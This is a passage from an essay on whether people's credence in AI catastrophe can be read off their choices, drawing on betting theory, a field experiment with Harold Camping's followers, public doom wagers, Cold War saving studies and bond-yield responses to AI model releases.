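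The other explanation is harder to dismiss. Ben might think that campaigning would remove 12.5 times as large a fraction of the risk once catastrophe was certain, perhaps because politicians would finally listen. He might equally think that it would then be too late to do much. If he thought campaigning would become only a quarter as effective, his present credence would be 1%. Neither opinion is unreasonable, so an interpreter has to find out how much he thinks campaigning would lower the probability of extinction after the news. The hypothetical choices therefore replace a question about how much Ben dreads extinction, on which decent people differ enormously, with one about politics, where evidence and charity constrain the answer more. But they don't fix his credence independently of his other credences.

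In *Bayesian Identification* (2019), Jay Lu shows that variation in people's choices after they receive information can reveal both their beliefs and their utilities, even when those utilities differ between states. The analyst needs choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, or under a single source whose workings are known. A 2016 UC Irvine announcement of a talk by Lu, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, describes a version that combines preferences before the information with choices after it. This version assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and that information changes their beliefs but not their tastes.

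Knowing how often each signal occurs helps an interpreter because a person's credences after the signals, weighted by those frequencies, must average to the credence beforehand. Suppose a farmer hears good and bad forecasts equally often. A bad forecast raises her credence in rain from 25% to 40%, and a good one lowers it to 10%. An interpreter who triples all her odds will say her credence starts at 50%, then rises to 67% after a bad forecast or falls to 25% after a good one. But 67% and 25% average 46%, not 50%, so this interpretation doesn't fit.

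Tsakas objects that the method needs many independent observations, which a one-off event such as an election can't provide. Extinction would also be a one-off event. An interpreter could imagine Ben reading many different reports, but imaginary reports have no frequencies, so the interpreter would need to know how often Ben expects to read each one, which is another of his credences. A bet on next month's news could reveal that credence if Ben values money next month equally whether or not humanity dies out decades later, but the interpreter would still need the likelihood ratios.

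Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond what anyone could choose. If he is right, an interpreter who knows what Ben would do in every possible situation still needs an assumption about his utilities, such as that a weekend in June is worth the same whatever happens in 2095. That assumption would have to come from principles about which utilities are reasonable.

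### When the question changes the answer

Another difficulty, which Ramsey noticed in 1926, is that offering someone a bet may change the opinion the bet is meant to measure, just as introducing an electric charge can disturb the field it is meant to detect. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, develop this into an argument against identifying credences with dispositions to bet. A woman who is fairly confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake if she has money on it. A man offered a bet on a horse may suspect that the bookmaker knows something. In both cases the disposition to bet reflects the credence the person would have when betting, which may differ from the one they have now.

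Suppose a foundation offers to pay for Ben's retraining, and he thinks such an offer is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. If the offer and the report are independent evidence, the offer doubles the effective likelihood ratios from 10 and 3 to 20 and 6. With a threshold of 20%, his credence before the offer was between 1.2% and 4%, rather than 2.4% and 7.7%.

The philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb think cases like the bookmaker's don't threaten the betting view, because the credence that matters for behavior is the one a person has after the offer, and the bet measures that credence correctly. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that we wanted to measure the credence the person had before the offer.

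A better defense compares Ben to a live wire with a circuit breaker that opens whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is arguably disposed to conduct electricity, even though testing for that disposition removes it. Ben could likewise be disposed to bet at his present odds but lose that disposition when somebody offers him a bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this defense attractive, but they note that the offer of a bet on almost anything may carry information. Interference would then be the rule rather than the exception, and they doubt that a disposition can be interfered with so regularly.

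They also consider an imaginary double of Ben, exactly like him until now, who bets in another possible world on what happens in ours. The double's bets can't affect our world, but he might still learn something about it from the chance to bet. And only someone who already understands what Ben's credence is could tell whether the double's bets match it.

Lewis's version is less vulnerable to this problem because his interpreter already knows what Ben would do and never has to ask him or offer him anything. Ben can read a report and resign without anyone proposing a bet. If someone does make him an offer, Lewis's theory counts it as part of his evidence. Elliott shows why this matters with the example of Karl, a cyclist who sees another cyclist coming toward him in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, and he would rather continue than stop. If he discovered that he couldn't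 change lanes, he might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. That choice would reverse his actual preference for continuing over stopping, but an interpreter who knew what he had learned could explain it. So if an offer changes Ben's credences, Lewis's interpreter has another likelihood ratio to work out, whereas a theory that equates credences with betting odds is refuted.

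### Remote and unsettled dispositions

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a more basic doubt with the example of a Zen monk who believes that a certain mountain lies across the valley but is indifferent among all things, and so has no preference between any two bets. A defender of preference-based theories could say that the monk would bet if someone coaxed him into wanting the prize. But Eriksson and Hájek doubted that such a remote disposition has much to do with what he believes now, since coaxing might change his opinions along with his desires.

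This is a good objection to some hypothetical choices but not all. Ben's resignation after reading a report could come from a credence he already has, just as running from the first clown one meets could come from an existing fear. But if he resigned only after a month at a retreat where everyone talked about extinction, the retreat might have given him values and opinions he doesn't have now. The certainty case, in which he would give up 25 weekends, is in between. Losing all hope for humanity might change what he cares about, and the calculation depends on that staying the same.

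Ben may also have no settled disposition, because he has never imagined reading such a report. Even if there is a fact about what he would do in each fully described situation, it could depend on trivial things. On a Sunday evening, dreading Monday's lessons, he might resign after a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. After a good day at school, he might stay unless the ratio was at least 100. With a threshold of 20%, his implied credence would be 7.7% on the Sunday and 0.25% after the good day.

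An interpreter can treat some of these reactions as lapses, since Lewis expected people to be only approximately rational. If Ben would resign at a ratio between 5 and 7 in nine situations out of ten, the interpreter can reasonably ignore the rest. Someone who has thought about AI risk for years may well be that consistent. But if Ben's reactions are spread evenly between 3 and 100, the interpreter has no reason to treat those at either end as mistakes, and adding more hypothetical situations won't help. Ben could make his reactions more consistent by thinking the matter over, but he might then be forming a credence rather than discovering one he already had.

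## A field experiment with people who expected the world to end

An interpreter who knew how Ben would react to every possible report still needed assumptions about his other credences and his values. In May 2011, four economists found people who thought the world was days from ending. The economists could estimate these people's credence that it would end from a single choice about money.

Harold Camping, the president of the American Christian network Family Radio, had announced that God would take the saved up to heaven on May 21. Everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until October 21, when God would destroy all creation. Camping worked out the year by dating Noah's flood to 4990 BC and reading a biblical warning of rain in seven days as a warning of destruction in 7,000 years. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in over 40 countries.

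If Camping was right, money would be useless after May 21, both to people in heaven and to people left on Earth. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this to measure belief by offering his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks.

### How the offer worked

The economists set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on May 8 and 15, and outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on May 14. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but they believe nobody can know the date. Their choices therefore indicate how much money people with similar beliefs wanted for waiting four weeks if they saw nothing special about May 21.

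Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The smallest amount circled was the person's cutoff. A coin toss then decided whether their choices would count. If so, a researcher drew one of the balls from a bag. Participants who had circled that amount got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others got a check for $5 that they could cash immediately.

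This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, makes it in people's interest to answer honestly. What they circle doesn't affect which ball the researcher draws, only whether they get the amount drawn later or $5 now. A woman who would wait for $20 but circles only amounts above $50 doesn't raise the offer, and if the researcher draws $30, she gets $5 now when she would rather have waited for the $30.

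Some participants, chosen at random, needed one coin to land heads for their choice to count, a 50% chance. The others needed four heads in a row, a chance of about 6%. Anyone who simply maximizes expected utility should circle the same amounts in both cases, because the coins make both payments less likely by the same factor. But Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people partly choose their religious beliefs, for instance because they think faith earns salvation, and that fewer would choose a belief that cost them more. If the world didn't end, circling every amount above $5 would pay $79 on average when the choice counted, $74 more than circling nothing. Allowing for the coins, people who circled nothing gave up an average of $37 in the group that needed one head and less than $5 in the group that needed four.

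### What people chose

The economists surveyed 27 people at the Bible study and 29 Adventists. They excluded a mother who had broken the rules by discussing the experiment with her daughter, the daughter, and two people who were only observing the group. That left 23 followers of Camping.

The Adventists' median cutoff was $7 and their average about $20. All but one of Camping's followers refused even $500, and the other had a cutoff of $200. The number of coins made no significant difference in either group, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 23.

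About half the people who had shown interest declined after reading the consent form. Others refused because the experiment seemed like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues think these were probably the stricter Christians, so the followers who took part may have been less devout than those who didn't.

### From $500 to 98.6%

Let *v* be a person's cutoff, *δ* the discount factor for four weeks, and *p* the person's credence that life will go on as usual. At the cutoff, $5 now and *v* later are equally good, so

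5 = *δ* × *p* × *v*.

Augenblick and colleagues assumed that the Adventists gave no special credence to the May 21 prediction. Setting *p* to 1 and *v* to 7 gives a discount factor of 5/7, or about 0.71. If Camping's followers had the same discount factor, one who refused $500 had a *p* of at most 5/(0.71 × 500), or 1.4%, and so a credence of at least 98.6% that the world would end. The same calculation gives 96.5% for the follower with a cutoff of $200.

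The minimum credence hardly depends on how patient the followers were. If they were perfectly patient, with a discount factor of 1, it would be 99%. If they valued a dollar in four weeks at 25 cents, it would be 96%. To explain the refusals by impatience alone, an interpreter would have to suppose that they valued a dollar in four weeks at a cent or less.

The calculation also assumes risk neutrality, that is, that $500 is worth exactly 100 times as much to a person as $5. Augenblick and colleagues prove that risk-averse followers would need an even higher credence to refuse, but their model assumes that people have only their savings and the check to live on after May 21. Followers who expected a paycheck in June might value $500 at somewhat less than 100 times $5, but this lowers the minimum credence only slightly. For a follower who has $2,000 a month to spend and values every 10% increase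 in spending equally, the minimum is 98.4%.

Distrust could also explain some refusals. The economists paid both sums by check and told participants that the bank would block the later checks only until they were due. If a follower still thought there was only a 50% chance of getting the later money, the minimum credence falls to 97.2%. Assuming that money would be worthless after the date doesn't inflate this minimum. A follower who thought money might still buy something would have had more reason to take the $500, so refusing it would imply an even higher credence.

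An interpreter could still reweight credences and utilities, as with Ben. A credence of 50% fits the refusals if the follower would care about money only a thirty-sixth as much after a failed prophecy. But people still need money for rent after a prophecy fails, so the principle of humanity counts heavily against this interpretation.

Loyalty is a more plausible alternative. A follower with a credence of 80% might have felt that circling $500 would betray God. The choices were private, so followers had no need to impress each other, but a believer wouldn't think the choices were hidden from God. Refusing also cost so little that mild reluctance could have been enough. Followers whose choices had a 50% chance of counting refused about as often as the rest, which is some evidence against this explanation, but $37 isn't much to someone who thinks salvation is at stake. Anyone who feared losing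 salvation on May 21 must have given the prophecy some credence, though perhaps not 98.6%.

Larger sums would have tested loyalty better, and could also have distinguished a credence of 98.6% from near certainty. A follower would have to refuse $7,000 to show a credence of at least 99.9%. The university's research ethics rules prevented the economists from offering such amounts.

Even with these doubts, the choices are a serious problem for the principle of charity. The followers had much the same Bible as the Adventists, 80% of whom had heard of Camping's prediction. An interpreter who considered only what was reasonable on that evidence would have concluded that both groups had a credence close to zero that the end would come on May 21. The followers' choices make that very hard to believe of them. Expecting an event that makes money worthless can therefore visibly change what people do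 beforehand, provided they expect it soon enough.

Their reactions after May 21 also fit a deep conviction. On an online message board, one member suggested that the end would come at midnight in Jerusalem, and eight other posts endorsed the idea within hours. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. Lewis's notion of fit requires an interpreter to account for such reactions, so the interpreter would have to give these people a prior credence in Camping's general scheme high enough to survive a failed date.

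### Why the same offer would fail for AI

Camping's followers placed almost all their credence in a period of less than four weeks, whereas people who worry about AI usually spread theirs over decades. If *h* is the hazard over the next four weeks, someone as patient as the median Adventist will have a cutoff of $7/(1 − *h*). If the hazard is constant, even a high credence in catastrophe within 25 years implies a very small *h*, because 25 years contains about 326 four-week periods.

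| Credence in catastrophe | Hazard over four weeks | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% within 25 years | 0.003% | $7.0002 |
| 10% within 25 years | 0.03% | $7.002 |
| 50% within 25 years | 0.2% | $7.015 |
| 50% within four weeks | 50% | $14 |
| 98.6% within four weeks | 98.6% | $500 |

A 10% credence in AI catastrophe within 25 years therefore adds less than a cent to the amount a person would want for waiting four weeks. The same is true for a perfectly patient person, who would want $5.002 instead of $5. An experiment with amounts in whole dollars could not detect this difference.

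On average, the Adventists gave Judgment Day a probability of about 40% within their lifetimes. Over forty years, that is a hazard of 0.1% every four weeks, which would add 0.7 cents to a $7 cutoff. Their choices looked like those of ordinary subjects in laboratory studies of patience. An observer who knew only their cutoffs could not have distinguished them from people who expected the world to last another million years. Ben is much more like these Adventists than like Camping's followers.

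A bigger sample would help only if it included millions of people. If one group shared Anna's credence of 1% and another shared Ben's 50%, both over 25 years, their average cutoffs should differ by about 1.5 cents. But the Adventists' average cutoff was about $13 above their median, so the standard deviation of their cutoffs was at least $13. With that much variation, a researcher would need roughly 12 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Offering payment in 25 years instead of four weeks would make the hazard matter more, but as with Ben's pension, an interpreter could not tell its effect apart from that of impatience.

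### Prepaid wagers on survival

A bet on human survival can run for many years if the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan, who considers AI doom a fanciful worry, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned of it. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

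Suppose both men care only about the money and discount the future at 2% a year. A guaranteed payment of $200 in 13 years is then worth about $155 today, so Yudkowsky expects to gain if his credence in having to pay is below 65%, and therefore his credence in catastrophe is above 35%. Caplan expects to gain if his credence in catastrophe is below 35%. The bet would have suited them even if their credences had been 36% and 34%, so an interpreter can't infer from it that they disagree as deeply as they say.

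The inference also depends on the interest rate. Doubling money in 13 years corresponds to a return of about 5.5% a year, so if Yudkowsky discounted the future at that rate, he could accept the $100 without any fear of AI. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. Yudkowsky said he wanted to use Caplan's perfect betting record to help save the world. Even an interpreter who doesn't take that entirely seriously can doubt that Yudkowsky accepted the terms simply because of his estimate of the risk.

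An ordinary loan due in 2030 has the same structure as the wager, since the borrower gets money now and repays it only if someone is still there to collect. Whatever his credence in catastrophe, a pessimist who can borrow at 4% should prefer the loan to Caplan's offer, and one whose bank charges 8% should prefer Caplan's offer. The choice between them therefore depends on the interest rate he can get, and his credence can affect only whether he takes either one.

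*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger wager. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay Grilo back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Assuming a 2% discount rate and no other motives, Colbourn should have accepted only if his credence in extinction by then was above about 46%. He did say that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom.

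But Colbourn had other motives. In the discussion of Grilo's post, he said that a major one was to show how serious he was. He also said that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that he expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. And he thought that $10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 at the end of 2027. That alone could make the wager attractive even to someone certain he would have to repay it. Still, he valued the campaign so highly because he thought catastrophe was likely and near, so his reasons are good evidence of a high credence, and the odds he accepted add little to that evidence.

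The wager is even less informative about Grilo. He calculated that shares would probably earn 5% a year after inflation, so the deal was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn owed. If he had completely trusted Colbourn to pay, he could have accepted it with a credence in extinction as high as 40%. His own estimate was one in ten million per year, so 40% is about a million times too high.

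Refusing a prepaid wager doesn't show that someone has a low credence. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030. He saw no advantage in such a wager over a low-interest loan, and a modest amount of extra money wouldn't have helped his research. He wanted other people's help, and suggested that capable people who expected advanced AI later than he did could act on his forecast for five years, after which he would act on theirs.

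A shorter period makes the wager harder to treat as an ordinary loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. Since the money doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is paying more than 18% a year above inflation. If an interpreter could rule out that Colbourn made the bet to publicize the danger, it would be good evidence that he has a high credence in catastrophe.

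Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks they would if they took their view seriously. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone with a 50% credence in doom also has a 50% credence in surviving to repay the debt, and someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe may have more important things to do than enjoy the last years.

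## Saving and bond prices under threat of catastrophe

A hazard spread over decades is too small to affect one person's choice between $5 now and more in four weeks. But if millions of people share a fear of catastrophe, it might measurably affect how much a country saves or how much interest its government pays. Economists looked for an effect on saving during the Cold War, when many people thought a world war likely within ten years. More recently, they have looked at how bond prices change when AI companies release new models.

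### Fear of nuclear war

In 1982 the American economist Joel Slemrod suggested that people who fear a nuclear war save less because they are less likely to live to spend the money. He tested this in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) by adding a measure of the threat to a standard equation for saving in the postwar United States. One measure was the setting of the "doomsday clock", which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* use to show how likely they think a nuclear conflict is. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. With either measure, Americans saved significantly less when the threat was greater.

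He didn't consider this conclusive. The clock reflects the opinions of a few editors, not savers, and one country's history contains few independent changes in the threat. Any other slow change over the same decades, such as easier consumer credit, could have produced the same correlation.

A comparison of countries avoids some of these problems. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used Gallup polls that asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. For twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, he used polls from 1981 to 1984 to calculate the share of people with an opinion who put the chance at 50% or more. In the United States the share was 54.5%, and the private sector saved 9.6% of its income. In Japan the figures were 38% and 19.3%. The polls didn't mention nuclear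 weapons, but most Americans thought a world war would involve their use.

Slemrod's main equation controlled for income growth, the numbers of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men who still worked. With these held constant, countries where the share of people who thought war likely was 10 percentage points higher had saving rates 4.1 percentage points lower. The version he published in 1990 covers nineteen countries and has the same estimate.

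That result depends on giving larger countries more weight. When he counted all countries equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it could easily have been due to chance. Swedes saved about as little as Americans, although only 30% of Swedes thought war likely. He also cites Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey, who found no consistent relationship between national saving and fear of war in several advanced countries.

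The estimate of 4.1 points also seems too large. If only the additional worriers saved less, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, which hardly anyone could do. So either everyone becomes more afraid when the share of worriers rises, or the polls reflect some other difference between the countries. The share of Americans who put the chance of world war at 50% or more fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. The estimate also implies that this fall should have raised the American saving rate by more than 9 points, roughly doubling it, but no such rise occurred.

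*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) compared individuals rather than countries, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. Their saving had also changed less favorably over time, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These differences remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, because everyone surveyed lived in the same economy and the psychological questions should have captured some general pessimism. But the surveys can't establish that fear caused the lower saving, since money troubles might make someone both save less and expect the worst.

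All three studies start with a measure of fear and test whether it goes with lower saving. An interpreter who knew only the saving rates could not infer the fear, because a Swede and an American who saved the same share of their income might have different expectations of war. The survey answers also have weaknesses. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, describe the economic expectations people report as fragile, dependent on context and only weakly linked to their decisions.

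The nuclear case should also be easier than the AI case, because the feared war was nearer. A 50% credence in a war within ten years that nobody would survive means a yearly hazard of about 6.7%, whereas Ben's 50% credence in AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the rest of the century, means about 0.9%.

### Shorter lives and lost jobs

The evidence is firmer that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) review several examples in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. In Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers gave them more accurate information. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

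Someone who expects to die early can still save for their children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to inherit. A risk of extinction should therefore reduce saving at least as much as an equal risk of one's own death alone. But a carrier of the Huntington's gene faces a far greater risk than Ben thinks he does, so the effect on Ben's saving may be too small to detect.

Recent research on AI and household saving has concentrated on jobs. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, used surveys of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. Economists would normally expect the opposite, because people who fear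 losing their income have a reason to save. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that some of the worried workers were likely already short of money or expected to be soon. An interpreter who knew only that these workers planned to save less might wrongly conclude that they expected the world to end.

### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. If a government promises to pay $100 in ten years and investors pay $80 for that promise today, the bond has a yield of about 2.3% a year. If investors pay more, the yield falls. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly.

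Chow and colleagues argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to transform the economy or to cause extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead by then, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract the same amount of savings.

For an investor who can buy as many bonds as they like, the condition for having bought the right amount is

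discount factor × (1 − hazard) × *m* × (1 + *r*) = 1,

where *r* is the real interest rate and *m* is how much the investor expects an extra dollar to be worth next year, compared with one today. The first two terms are the product that governed Ben's saving. If income won't change, *m* is 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and no hazard, *r* is about 1%. A hazard of 3% raises it to 4.1%. Growth works through *m*, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more of them.

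When the numbers are small, this gives a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* ≈ (1 − discount factor) + hazard + growth / *σ*.

Here *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If *σ* is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, growth of 1% goes with a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues take as their example of what well-behaved AI might achieve, would raise it to 31%. But quite different beliefs can lead to the same rate, as these examples with *σ* equal to 1 show:

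| Discount factor | Expected growth | Yearly hazard | Credence in extinction within 25 years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 40% | 4% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 53% | 4% |

A low rate is more informative than a high one. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. If people don't prefer later spending for its own sake and don't expect to get poorer, the rule limits the hazard to 1.6% a year, or about 15% over ten years. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish similarly concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

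These limits are not strict, however, because uncertainty about future wealth lowers interest rates. People who think they might become much richer or much poorer save more in case they become poorer. If AI raises both the hazard and this uncertainty, their effects on interest rates can cancel.

The link between growth and interest rates also has exceptions that don't apply to extinction. If people care only about having more than their neighbors, growth that enriches everyone doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. The same is true if new products that people badly want keep appearing. In both cases, extinction would still make saving pointless.

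Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using forecasts from dozens of countries. When professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. But changes in growth forecasts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real rate changes, so other factors explain most of the movement in rates.

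### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

Looking only at the days around news about AI reduces the influence of other factors. Andrews and Farboodi did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, latest version July 2026). They studied US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell around these dates, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points, and were still lower six weeks later.

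Other news also moves bond yields, so the economists compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, long-term yields fell by more than chance could easily explain, even after a correction for testing many bonds. When they widened the window to 30 days on each side, the result no longer passed the corrected test.

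They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Around the time of 17 of the releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and yields fell markedly. Around the other 13, the date moved later, and yields hardly changed.

So good news about AI progress went with lower interest rates, which is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule suggests if progress makes either rapid growth or extinction more likely. To see what investors might have concluded from the releases, Andrews and Farboodi used a model in which a single imaginary investor consumes everything the economy produces. They found that interest rates for lending that starts in ten years fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. In their model,

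change in the rate = 2 × change in expected yearly growth + change in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome.

The 2 comes from their assumption that an extra dollar loses about 2% of its value when spending rises by 1%. They found little sign that changes in uncertainty about growth played a role. If only growth expectations changed, they fell by 0.049 percentage points per release. If only the probability of an extreme outcome changed, it fell by 0.098 points. But the formula also allows any mixture of the two, including some in which they move in opposite directions:

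| Change in expected yearly growth | Change in yearly probability of an extreme outcome |
|---|---|
| −0.049 points | none |
| none | −0.098 points |
| +0.051 points | −0.2 points |
| −0.1 points | +0.102 points |

In the last row, investors become more afraid of an extreme outcome, and the bond yields are the same.

An extreme outcome in this model is anything that makes money useless, such as extinction or an economy so productive that everyone can have whatever they want. Nobody will pay for a bond that pays out only after they are dead or only when they already have everything, so we can't tell from bond prices which of the two investors expect. If investors raised their credence in extinction by 0.1 points a year and lowered their credence in limitless abundance by 0.198 points, yields would fall just as if they had somewhat lowered their credence in extinction and changed no other opinion.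 The same difficulty arose for bets in the case of Mr. Smith, who wouldn't care about money without his wife.

Andrews and Farboodi ruled out the possibility that investors had changed only their credence in an extreme outcome within the next ten years. If lowering that credence from 10% to 5% had been the only change, every asset that pays out in ten years would have risen in value by the same proportion, about 5.6% (0.95/0.90). The price ratio of ordinary to inflation-protected government bonds of the same maturity would have stayed the same. But that ratio rose for longer maturities, so investors must have changed some other belief as well, perhaps about inflation.

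The size of the changes is another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes explain most of the fall. If they did, the yearly probability of such an outcome would have dropped by a total of 2.93 percentage points over 30 releases. Unless other news kept pushing it back up, investors in 2022 would have had to believe there was at least a 2.9% chance of an extreme outcome in each year from 2032 onwards, which comes to more than 50% over 25 years. A charitable interpreter would hesitate to attribute that belief to bond traders when few of them had given AI much thought.

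### Other explanations of the same yields

Andrews and Farboodi consider their estimates surprisingly large and discuss several explanations in which investors expect more growth, not less. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that AI progress makes US government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows almost as fast, but most government spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. By that measure, the 0.09-point fall in yields they report around 17 releases could mean that expected growth rose by only about 0.013 points.

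Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against government default mostly didn't change, though it should have fallen if investors had become less worried about default. Less fear of inflation would explain lower yields on ordinary bonds, but it wouldn't explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. So safer debt may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

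Another explanation is that AI may make people who own shares in AI companies much richer and people who live on wages poorer. If the people who expect to lose are the ones who buy government bonds, they will save more, and yields will fall even though the economy as a whole is growing faster. The economist Caleb Maresca has modeled this, and his abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Under his main assumptions, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result with a model in which AI mainly enriches people who are already wealthy. Because the wealthy save a larger share of what they have, demand for safe investments rises.

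Fear of a catastrophe that people survive would also lower yields. If AI ruined the economy but the government still paid its debts, a bond would be especially valuable because it would pay out when people most needed the money. Fear of extinction would raise yields. AI catastrophe includes both extinction and a permanent loss of human control, so investors could become more afraid of both, and bond yields might rise, fall or stay the same.

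None of these explanations accounts for yields falling after good news about AI but not rising after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Even around the 13 disappointing releases, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that AI would reach human level by 2040.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, makes the pattern harder to explain. He added open models, whose weights anyone can download, such as those of Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 47 releases. Long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around the 23 open ones. The change across all 47 was close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no clear difference between releases that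 brought the forecast date closer and those that pushed it back.

If the contrast is real, investors were reacting to more than technological progress, which is much the same in open and closed models. On the extreme-outcome reading, they thought open models made extinction or abundance more likely, and some prominent critics of open models consider them more dangerous. But firms that want to run open models themselves may also have to borrow for computers, which would raise interest rates even if no one was thinking about extinction. Björkegren warns that the data are still sparse, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend.

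### Whose credence is a bond price?

Even if economists agreed on the right model, a bond price need not correspond to anyone's credence. Suppose the economy isn't growing, everyone has the same discount factor, and each doubling of spending is worth the same to everyone. People who account for 90% of all spending put the hazard of extinction at 0.1% a year, and the rest put it at 5%. The bond price will then be what it would be if everyone put the hazard at

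0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

although nobody does.

The average would also change even if nobody changed their mind. The pessimists spend more now and buy fewer bonds, so if humanity survives, they have less to spend later. After 25 years, their share of spending would have fallen from 10% to about 3%, and the hazard that fits the bond price would have fallen from 0.59% to 0.25%. An economist who interpreted the price as a single investor's credence would conclude that this investor had gradually become less worried.

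*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth had not yet shown up in interest rates. One reason the opinions of people who work on AI have so little effect on rates may be that these people own only a small share of the world's savings. Many of the largest holders of government bonds are central banks, pension funds and insurers, which often hold them because of regulations or because they need safe reserves.

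An interpretivist might answer that the market itself has a credence, the one that best rationalizes its prices. But an interpreter would have even more trouble with the market than with Ben. The principle of humanity excluded some interpretations of Ben because they gave him desires that hardly any person has. It is much less clear what a bond market could reasonably want, or what evidence it has had. A model with a single imaginary investor can be useful for predicting prices, but that doesn't show that the market has a credence.

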